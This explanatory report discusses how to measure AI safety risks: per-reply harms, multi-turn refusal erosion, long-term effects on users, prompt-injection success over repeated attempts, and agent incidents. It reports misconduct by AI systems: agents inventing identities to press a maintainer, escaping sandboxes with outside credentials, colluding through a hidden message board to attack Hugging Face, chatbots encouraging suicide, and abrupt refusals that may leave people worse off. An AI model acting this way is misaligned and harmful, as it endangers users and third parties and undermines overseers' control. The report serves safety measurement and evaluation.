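| One reply is enough | A wrong drug dose | Undesired responses per 1,000 questions of that kind |
| Risk rises during a conversation | A model refuses at first and gives in later | Failure rate at each turn, and share of conversations of a stated length with at least one failure |
| A person changes over weeks | Dependence, an entrenched delusion, a lost skill | Share of users harmed over a stated period, compared with similar people who didn't use the system |

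### Harm from a single reply

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) cites studies and case reports in which general-purpose chatbots gave wrong doses or overlooked a reason not to take a drug. Someone who takes ten times the right dose is in danger whether the chatbot gave that dose in its first answer or its fiftieth, so a rate per dosing question suits this harm.

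Asking each test question only once can still give a wrong estimate of this rate, because a dangerous answer may become more likely as the conversation goes on.

### Conversations that become riskier

Salmani and Lewis tested this with two requests that a model should refuse. One was for specialised medical advice, including medication doses, and the other for information about building weapons. They used three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pressing for an answer, and a separate classifier labelled every reply as safe or unsafe.

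| Model | Request | Safe at 1st reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

All three models would have received a perfect safety score on weapons in a single-message test, but by the 51st reply, more than half of their answers were unsafe.

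The simulated user's messages became safer over time, by the classifier's labels, while the model's replies got worse. Salmani and Lewis suggest that a model's earlier concessions stay in the conversation and make further ones more likely. They also caution that an innocent-looking follow-up question can still pursue the original goal. No human checked the classifier's labels. The study tested only two requests on three fairly small models, so it can't give a failure rate for commercial chatbots.

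Short tests are a poor guide to long conversations when the risk rises from turn to turn. Suppose the chance of a first failure is 1 in 1,000 at each of the first ten turns and 1 in 100 at each of the next ten (invented numbers). A ten-turn test would find failures in 1% of conversations, and extrapolating from it would predict 2% for twenty turns, while the true figure would be 10.5%.

### Simulated users in distress

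Most distressed users aren't trying to break a chatbot's rules. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) therefore simulated users who each had one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as getting a false belief confirmed or getting help with a risky plan. Each of the 30 simulated users had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama. The audit, called SIM-VAIL, had 810 conversations, with a median of 8 turns and a maximum of 10. One language model played the users, and other models rated how concerning the replies were, from 1 to 10.

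The chatbot's replies became more concerning as conversations went on, especially for simulated users with mania or psychosis. But some conversations stayed safe throughout, some became concerning soon after the first turn, and in others the replies became concerning and then improved. Simulated healthy users with the same six aims got replies that were less concerning.

Part of the rise probably came from the simulated users, who were instructed to provoke a failure. When Weilnhammer and colleagues substituted a calmer user message for the one just before a chatbot's first seriously concerning reply, the new reply was much safer. But the design could also hide some of the rise, because a conversation ended once the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed. Later turns therefore came disproportionately from conversations that were going well.

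In a second experiment, Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced the chatbot's own first seriously concerning reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were less concerning for all five turns they tracked. The simplest conversion to a yearly risk treats turns as independent, and this result is direct evidence against doing so. Preventing one bad reply may prevent later ones too.

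*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested public products instead of the underlying models. Its six simulated users ranged from teenagers to an elderly widow, and all were thinking about suicide or planning it. They held 960 conversations of 20 turns with Replika, three versions of Character.AI and four general chatbots. A language model then flagged harmful behaviour in the replies, such as validating hopelessness or discouraging human contact.

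| Product | Conversations with five or more flags |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The products also responded differently to a worsening crisis. GPT-5.5 was safer with users who were planning suicide than with those who were only thinking about it. The share of its conversations with five or more flags fell from 23.3% to 10.0%, while Grok's share rose from 65% to 100%. In 71% of companion apps' conversations with users who were planning suicide, the app glorified or normalised suicide, encouraged the user to act, or gave information about methods.

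Grok recognised the crisis in 85% of its conversations but still had one of the highest rates of harmful behaviour.

Thinking and planning were covered in separate conversations, so the comparison shows how the products respond to a more severe crisis, not whether their responses get worse between the first turn and the twentieth. Six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour, but Liao and colleagues didn't report checking the model's flags against human ratings. They acknowledge that the model may flag harm more readily when the user is more explicit.

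The choice of unit matters here too. Claude Sonnet 5 had at least one flag in 46.7% of conversations but five or more in only 10.0%. It averaged 1.4 flags per conversation, so at most 7% of its replies had a flag, assuming one reply per turn. If the flags had fallen at random, about three quarters of conversations would have had at least one, so the flags were clustered in fewer conversations.

### OpenAI's claim of 95% reliability

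OpenAI stated in October 2025 that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability in longer conversations". It based the test conversations on real-world scenarios it chose because they were likely to cause failures. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) describes a 40-turn test on requests for suicide and self-harm instructions. The August version of GPT-5 got worse as the conversation grew longer, while the October version was more stable.

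OpenAI's post doesn't define "reliability". If it means that 95% of conversations had no failures, the result is good for such hard cases. If it means that 95% of *replies* were acceptable, and failures were independent, only about 13% of 40-reply conversations would have no failures. Failures probably cluster, so the real share would be higher, but nobody outside OpenAI can calculate it from the published figure.

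| Test | Length | Were the users real? |
|---|---|---|
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Up to 10 turns | No, simulated and told to provoke failures |
| Salmani and Lewis | Up to 51 replies | No, simulated and adversarial |
| Liao and colleagues | 20 turns | No, simulated people in crisis |
| OpenAI | 40 turns, according to Morrin | No, test conversations based on real-world scenarios |

Simulated users may exaggerate the danger because they keep pressing without getting tired or being interrupted. In SIM-VAIL, clinicians rated 80% of the exchanges they saw as broadly plausible or better, but plausible messages can still be rare. The failure rates above therefore shouldn't be used as estimates of the rate among real users.

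The tests may also be too easy in one respect, because real conversations can be much longer. Morrin mentions a 16-year-old who sent ChatGPT more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts before he died. That is about 60 times the length of the longest test in the table.

Danger can also build up across separate conversations, and testing a single transcript will not reveal it. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", which are short notes about worrying things a user has written. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them when a serious safety concern comes up later. In tests across several conversations, safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI again gave no absolute rates.

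### Changes in people over weeks

Transcripts can show that a chatbot is behaving badly, but researchers have to follow real people to show that weeks of use change them. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, did this in a four-week trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic.

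The differences between these groups were small. Voice users ended the month slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than text users. People assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent. Even these results aren't purely randomised comparisons, because Fang and colleagues adjusted them for time spent with the chatbot, and the assigned version affected that time. People with the engaging voice used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day on average, compared with about 4.4 minutes for text users.

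Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one makes people lonelier than not using one. Loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did socialising with other people, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both.

The finding about heavy use is a correlation. People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjusting for their starting scores. But they chose how long to chat, and people who become lonely for other reasons may chat more.

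*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment that randomised how warmly the chatbot behaved. The researchers altered the internal workings of a Llama model to create five versions, whose behaviour ranged from cold and formal to relationship-seeking. They assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday over four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

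In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. Yet people were on average about 6 points sadder when conversations with the relationship-seeking versions ended, and this difference grew over the month. A single-session test would have overstated the appeal of these versions and couldn't have shown that attachment was growing.

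Attachment isn't an injury in itself. The experiment may also have caused some of the sadness, which rose mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to psychosocial health from four weeks of use. That is a reason to doubt claims of lasting benefit, but it isn't evidence of damage.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) comes closest to comparing chatbot use with no chatbot use. For three weeks, one group talked with a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day while the other played word games. The trial found no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. After one week and after two, the chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect with others, the opposite of what one would expect if the chatbot were replacing people.

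*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covered a much longer period, but without randomisation. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used Character.AI intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and sustained use was associated with lower well-being. The association was tiny. One standard deviation more use at the start was associated, through continued use, with well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later.

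Less time with other people seemed to account for most of the link between use and well-being at the second survey. But Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only in that survey, so they can't tell whether the chatbot displaced friends or people with few friends turned to the chatbot. Another problem is that 63% of participants dropped out, though nearly all of them did so because they left the survey platform. Heavy users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues corrected for these differences statistically, but they couldn't correct for differences they didn't measure.

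Other correlations are weak too. In *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), people who had longer sessions tended to be lonelier, but the correlation of 0.10 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in loneliness. How often people used the chatbot was not significantly related to loneliness.

These studies measured average changes, which can hide severe harm to a few people. If the 981 participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial had been typical ChatGPT users, we would expect fewer than one of them to show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. The trials therefore give almost no information about entrenched delusions. They also mainly measured feelings and relationships, so they can't show whether people who let a chatbot do their writing get worse at writing.

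### Judging whole dialogues

Morrin argues that evaluators should judge the whole dialogue instead of the last message. They would score every turn and report when the first warning sign appears, how it develops, and whether the chatbot's safety advice persists. Short tests use fewer resources, so he suggests occasionally checking their results against much longer conversations. Evaluators could also estimate how many turns usually pass before the first high-risk sign, which would help predict how many conversations of a given length will contain one.

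Morrin thinks transcripts alone aren't enough, because two people can write similar things in very different states of mind, and the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. He therefore wants researchers to ask people after a conversation how certain they are of their beliefs, whether they would consider evidence against them, and how strongly they want to continue, and to follow up on their sleep and behaviour. For severe harms, he proposes that clinicians report suspected cases and that patients donate transcripts, which researchers could link to health records with consent.

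Harm may build up over many interactions even if a chatbot never breaks its rules. Li, Jiang and Liu argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that every post in a feed can be acceptable while the feed as a whole shows someone only a narrow range of views. Their example for chatbots is a user who keeps asking whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply may be sympathetic and plausible, so a count of undesired responses would be zero, yet together the replies may make it harder for the user to consider another explanation.

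Li, Jiang and Liu use the term "trajectory neglect" for underestimating harms that depend on a history of use. Their argument is a convincing warning against assuming that long-term use is safe because single replies are acceptable. It doesn't show that such harm is common, and they don't claim it does. They point out that among adolescents, the association between social media use and well-being was positive for some, negative for others and small or absent for the rest.

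We can't tell from documented cases how common the harm is either. Morrin describes a 56-year-old man who killed his mother and himself after months of conversations in which ChatGPT appeared to validate his paranoid beliefs about her. The case is a strong reason to investigate how chatbots respond to delusions over long periods. But it doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused the deaths, because people with delusions may also seek out agreement.

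Some people also benefit from regular use. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) describes a week-long experiment in which, on four of the seven days, people who had just talked with a chatbot were less lonely than a control group. The analysis included only those who completed all seven days, and it measured relief right after a session. The result is therefore compatible with Kirk and colleagues' finding that a month of use brought no discernible benefit.

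A safety measure can also do harm. Many chatbots abruptly refuse to continue when suicide comes up, which Morrin compares to a psychotherapist walking out when the conversation gets difficult. Research on psychotherapy and crisis lines suggests that breaking off contact can leave people worse off, although nobody has shown this for a particular chatbot rule. A test that scores only the last message could count such a refusal as a success. Morrin proposes supervised experiments that compare ways of ending these conversations and measure what happens to people afterwards.

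## Which unit fits attackers who retry and agents that act for hours?

A rate per 100,000 turns averages over whatever people happen to write, but attackers look for the inputs most likely to work and keep trying until one does. For attacks, the figure that matters is therefore the chance of success within a given number of attempts.

### One success may be enough

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

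1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A developer may correctly report that 99% of attacks fail, but an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts still has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. For many harms, one success is enough, since a stolen password works however many attempts failed before it.

Zou's talk *Current State of AI Agent Security* describes a public competition, on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan, where people attacked 50 AI agents. They caused a policy violation in about 4% of chats, yet the talk's summary gives an attack success rate of 100%. Both figures can be correct if the second is the share of agents that violated a policy at least once.

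### Hidden instructions after 1, 10 and 100 attempts

The most detailed figures on repeated attempts concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. For example, an e-mail that a user wants summarised might contain hidden text telling the agent to send the user's recent messages to a stranger. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time. Attackers succeeded within 10 attempts 33.6% of the time, and within 100 attempts 63% of the time.

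Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 gives results for up to 15 attempts on a newer benchmark. Here are some of the measured results next to those one would expect from independent attempts:

| Model | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
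| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The measured figure is lower than the simple formula predicts every time, because some tasks are easy to hijack and others resist almost every attempt. When one attempt on a resistant task fails, the others usually fail too. The same clustering makes the share of users affected smaller than it would be if harm were spread evenly. The formula is a fair approximation for 10 attempts on Opus 4.5 but badly wrong for 100.

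The rows for Opus 4.5 come from an older Gray Swan benchmark, so they can't be compared with the rest. Anthropic still reported results after 100 attempts for Opus 4.8 in May 2026, but it has since retired the benchmark it used for them because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. The new benchmark uses 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models, so even its one-attempt figure is a success rate for proven attacks and a poor guide to the risk from a random web page.

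Other developers report less. According to a VentureBeat comparison, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gives a single score for prompt injection, and Google had published no such test for Gemini 3. Independent results now fill part of the gap. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan's testers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time, and an open Nvidia model 94.3% of the time.

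### Attempts, targets and costs

A model can have similar attack success rates per attempt in two settings but very different rates per target. In another of Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and at each of 14 scenarios in which the model operated a graphical desktop. Against Opus 5 with extended thinking, 0.56% of the coding attempts and 0.54% of the desktop attempts succeeded. But the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 coding scenarios (33%) and in only 1 of the 14 desktop scenarios (7%).

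All of the roughly 15 successes on the desktop were in that one scenario, where about one attempt in 13 worked. An attacker who can choose a target will choose that one, so neither 0.54% nor 7% is their chance of success.

The results also depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed. On a graphical desktop, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards on.

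Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the exact set-up of their target, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. But attackers can also practise on other models. NIST, the US standards agency, found that attacks which beat robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones. The first attempt a developer sees may therefore follow many attempts elsewhere. Attempts are also getting easier to make. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to find such attacks automatically, so that the company can fix the weaknesses before release. Criminals could presumably build something similar.

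If attempts cost almost nothing, a limit of 10 or 100 attempts is arbitrary. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, instead compares four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. This cost is easier to compare with an attacker's budget than a number of attempts is, although it will fall as attackers' tools improve.

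An attacker can also try one text on many victims. Suppose 10,000 agents read a web page with a hidden instruction that has a 0.2% chance of working on each agent (invented numbers). On average, it would hijack 20 of them. But if the agents are copies of one model doing similar work, they tend to react alike, so the actual number could be zero or several thousand.

### Actions, tasks, runs and hours

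Agents cause a similar problem without any attacker, because a single request can lead to hours of work. A developer can count unsanctioned actions, those the operator has not allowed, per action, per task or per hour. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions over four hours to finish a task, and one action in 10,000 is unsanctioned. The table compares it with two new versions, one that splits the same work into 400 smaller steps and one that works twice as fast. All the numbers are invented, and all three versions take the same number of unsanctioned actions per task.

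| Unsanctioned actions | Original agent | Smaller steps | Twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per 10,000 actions | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Per 100 tasks | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Per 1,000 hours | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The version with smaller steps looks safer per action and the faster version looks more dangerous per hour, but a customer with 100 tasks would get two unsanctioned actions from any of the versions. The rate per task is the best guide for that customer. A rate per hour is better for an agent that watches a server day and night, because its task has no natural end.

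A run is one attempt at a task from start to finish. If an operator launches five runs and keeps the best result, the task has five chances to go wrong, so a rate per run understates the risk per task.

### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* counts incidents by run and by action. In July 2026 AISI had seven models attempt simulated hacking challenges in a total of 122 runs. In 10 runs, or about 8%, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, or 1.9 per affected run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several identities to press the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, so these counts measure unsanctioned actions rather than injuries or losses.

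| Model | Runs | Affected runs | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The 8% depends on how many times AISI ran each model. If AISI had run all seven equally often and each model's rate had stayed the same, the overall figure would have been about 3%.

The average of 1.9 is no better a description, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort. The runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI's post doesn't give the total number of actions or the hours of operation, so readers can't calculate a rate per action or per hour.

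These percentages come from test conditions, so none of them is a rate for ordinary use. AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it had to go beyond the intended task to succeed. AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra with differently worded instructions showed that changing even one such condition can make a large difference.

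The same caution applies to Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running agents. Most of the more than 1,800 scenarios could only be solved by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The drop is good evidence of improvement on these scenarios, but neither percentage predicts how often a customer's agent will escape. The outputs of Mythos 5.2 also referred to a suspected test more often than those of other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

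### Longer tasks and many copies

The number of users is a poor measure of exposure once agents work for long periods. If an agent has a constant 1 in 1,000 chance per hour of doing something unsanctioned (an invented figure), the chance of at least one such event is 0.1% in a one-hour task and 9.5% in a 100-hour task. As customers give agents longer tasks, the rates per task and per user will both rise, even if the agent is no more dangerous in any one hour.

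One customer can also run many agents at once. Astera's *Anthropic представила Claude Fable 5.2 и Mythos 5.2* describes an Anthropic experiment in which more than a thousand agents spent eight days building an operating system. A thousand agents working the whole time would have run for 192,000 hours, or about 22 years. A single customer who ordered the project would have added eight days to the total user-years.

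Developers could publish agent-hours, the running time of all copies added together, next to the number of users. They would also need to separate these hours by what the agents are allowed to do, because an hour with access to a company's payments carries more risk than an hour in a folder of test files. Even then, doubling agent-hours by running twice as many copies may not double the risk if the copies can work together.

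### One attack or 700?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) an incident from July 2026. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

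This is one event if we count attacks and 700 if we count agents. The rate per agent depends on which agents the denominator includes. About 58% of the agents on the message board joined in, but agents on the board were not typical, since many had found it while looking for ways to cheat. If OpenAI launched between 10,000 and 100,000 agents, between 0.7% and 7% of them joined.

A register of incidents should count the attack on Hugging Face once, because its events were connected and the OECD definition allows a series of events to be a single incident. If the register entered 700 incidents, July 2026 would look far worse than a month in which one agent did equal damage alone.

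The 700 is still important to anyone studying the models, because it shows that the behaviour was not a quirk of one agent. But it isn't 700 independent pieces of evidence. The agents read each other's messages and gave each other assignments, and many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. Statisticians allow for this kind of dependence with an effective sample size:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

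where n is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between their behaviour. With a correlation of only 0.1 (an invented value), 1,200 agents are about as informative as 10 independent ones. A narrow error bar around the 58% would therefore be wrong.

A rate per agent from this case also can't be scaled to larger or smaller groups. METR found that the agents together reached milestones that they could not have reached alone. Ten agents might never have built a message board, so multiplying a rate from small tests by the number of agents would have missed the danger. The clearest report gives all four numbers: one attack, about 700 participants, about 1,200 agents in contact and tens of thousands launched.

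### A yearly probability for the whole deployment

For a catastrophe that could kill thousands of people, the useful figure is the probability that at least one happens in a year, counting every copy of the system. Rates per message or per user make little sense here, because most of the victims might never have used the system, and a careful user would be in as much danger as a careless one. The count should include copies inside the developer's own company, since both the Hugging Face attack and AISI's incident happened during testing, before any customer was involved.

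Suppose this probability is 1% a year (an invented figure). At 18 billion messages a week, that would be one catastrophe per 94 trillion messages, which sounds negligible. If traffic doubled and the yearly probability stayed at 1%, the rate per message would halve, though nobody would be safer. A yearly probability is easier to understand and to combine over several years. At a constant 1% a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is about 9.6%. The yearly figure still needs a definition of catastrophe, because the risk of an event that kills a thousand people is different from the risk of one that kills a million.

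Anthropic currently states this kind of risk in words. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. One reader may take "low" to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in 100,000, and they may assume different time periods.

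Any statement of the risk, in numbers or in words, rests on judgement, because nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. This is the main objection to using a number, and it is a serious one, because a figure like 0.3% may look like a measurement when it is somebody's opinion. A developer also has an interest in making the risk look low, whether it uses numbers or words. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards in his newsletter, headed his discussion of one of Anthropic's autonomy assessments "We Are Being Gaslit Here" (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

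If a developer publishes a number and shows how it was calculated, critics can at least see what they disagree about. Suppose that a developer expects 50 serious attempts a year to misuse its model for a mass attack, that 2% get past the safeguards, and that 1 in 1,000 of those ends in catastrophe (all invented figures). The estimated risk of catastrophe is then 0.1% a year. If the last step could be ten times more or less likely, the developer should report a range from 0.01% to 1%.

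Tests of repeated attacks can inform the second step, and forecasts of a model's riskiest queries may help too. The last step will remain largely a judgement, but outside experts can make their own estimates of it, and near misses can show that an estimate was too low. A regulator who wants to set a limit on catastrophic risk also needs an estimate more definite than "low" to compare with that limit.

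## How low a rate can an evaluation measure?

Testing can't measure the rate of AI catastrophes, and even much more common events are hard to measure. If a developer finds no failures of some kind, the model may never fail in that way, or the test may have been too small to catch a failure that will happen thousands of times a day in real use.

### The rule of three

If an event doesn't occur in N independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/N. Medical researchers use this rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 people. To derive it, let p be the true rate. The chance of N trials without an event is (1 − p)ᴺ, and the upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is only 5%:

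(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* uses the exact formula, but the difference matters only for small samples. With 1,000 trials, the exact bound is 0.299% and the rule of three gives 0.3%.

| Independent trials without an event | Upper bound on the rate | Events per 1,000 user-years at that rate (1,170 messages a year) |
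|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 per 100,000 | 3,510 |
| 10,000 | 30 per 100,000 | 351 |
| 100,000 | 3 per 100,000 | 35 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3 per 100,000 | 3.5 |

Treating an upper bound as an estimate can overstate a risk. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that, under regulatory guidance, drug companies should use the rule of three for side effects that doctors reported only after a drug went on sale. If the drug was tested on 200 patients, the upper bound for such a side effect is 1.5%, so a European leaflet would list it as "common" even if the true rate is one in a million.

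The rule also applies to subgroups. If 200 of 10,000 test prompts are in Polish and the model passes them all, its failure rate in Polish could still be 1.5%.

The formula also gives the detection floor, which is the lowest rate that a test of a given size can be expected to reveal. An event with a rate of 3/N has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in N trials. At GPT-5.4's production rate of 3.7 undesired responses about self-harm per 100,000 turns, a developer would need about 81,000 turns to be 95% sure of seeing one. To measure the rate with a standard error of 10% of the rate itself, the developer would need about 100 such responses, and so about 2.7 million turns.

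Showing that a fix has worked is harder still. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test with no failures should raise the odds that the failure rate is half its old level rather than unchanged. With 520 prompts, the size of a well-known set of harmful requests called AdvBench, a clean result multiplies those odds by about 14 if the old rate was 1%, but by only 1.3 if it was 0.1%. Even 100,000 clean trials can't double the odds if the old rate was below about 1.4 per 100,000. GPT-5.2's production rate for extremism was already lower than that, at 0.8 per 100,000.

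### Messages that aren't independent

The N in the rule of three counts independent trials. If a chatbot has given someone ten good replies about their medication, the eleventh will probably be good too, so grading it adds little information. The formula for the effective number of agents in the Hugging Face attack also works for messages, with each user's messages as one group:

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

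Here m is the number of messages per user and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes for one user. Suppose an evaluator grades 30,000 replies, 30 for each of 1,000 users, and finds no failures. If ρ is 0.2 (an invented value), those replies give about as much information as 4,400 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.07%, compared with 0.01% if all the replies were independent. If all replies to a user always had the same outcome, the effective sample size would be 1,000, and the bound would be 0.3%.

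Ordinary error bars don't help when a test finds no failures. They estimate uncertainty from the variation in the data, and such a test has none, so the error bar has zero width. This is also true of the clustered standard errors that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) proposes to allow for the correlation between related questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds that intervals of this type can fail on small tests too, and *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites similar warnings from medicine about rare or unobserved events. When the correlation is unknown, the cautious choice is to use the number of users or conversations as N.

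A random sample of turns from hundreds of millions of users largely avoids the problem because it seldom includes the same person twice. The correlation matters much more in test sets with many versions of one prompt and in studies that collect complete histories from a few hundred volunteers.

### False alarms and missed cases

Someone also has to decide whether each reply or message counts as an event. For large samples, developers use a classifier, which produces the false alarms that OpenAI warned about.

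Suppose that 1 in 10,000 messages shows signs of psychosis, and that a classifier catches 80% of them but also flags 0.05% of all other messages (invented numbers). A million messages would give this result:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 messages with signs of psychosis | 80 | 20 |
| 999,900 other messages | 500 | 999,400 |

The classifier flags 580 messages, almost six times the true number, and 86% of the flags are false alarms. This share is smaller when the event is more common, but it can still be large. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that at a prevalence of 0.1%, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of detections false.

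If the classifier's error rates are known, a formula called the Rogan–Gladen estimator recovers the true rate:

true rate = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

where s is the share of real cases that the classifier catches and f is the share of other messages that it wrongly flags. In the example this gives (0.058% − 0.05%) / (80% − 0.05%), or 0.01%, which is correct.

But the developer has to estimate f, and at this prevalence a small error in f can make the corrected rate badly wrong. If people check 10,000 harmless messages, they should find about 5 false alarms. They might easily find 3 by chance, and the corrected rate would then be 0.035%, more than three times too high. If they found 7, the corrected rate would be negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments were similar, sets the corrected rate to zero in such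 cases. Such a zero only means that the flags are no more frequent than the estimated false alarms.

The errors may also differ between the messages that people checked and the rest of the traffic. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval for corrected rates and a way to allocate hand-labelling that narrows the interval. Both help with chance errors in the labelled sample, but not with an unrepresentative sample.

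Having people read all 580 flagged messages would remove the false alarms. The 20 missed cases are harder to find because they are among almost a million unflagged messages. A reader would have to read about 150,000 of them to be 95% sure of finding even one missed case.

Finding no cases is also weaker evidence of a low rate if the classifier misses some real ones. If it catches a share s of real cases and flags nothing in N messages, the upper bound on the rate is 3/(s × N). With 30,000 messages, the bound is 0.05% for a classifier that catches a fifth of real cases, compared with 0.01% for one that catches them all. No correction formula can recover the true rate from a count of zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge of customer transactions that recognised only about 20% of known failure patterns and flagged nothing in one dataset.

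### How Deployment Simulation works

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, which it published in June 2026, is an attempt to measure low rates in realistic conversations before a model's release. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
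2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
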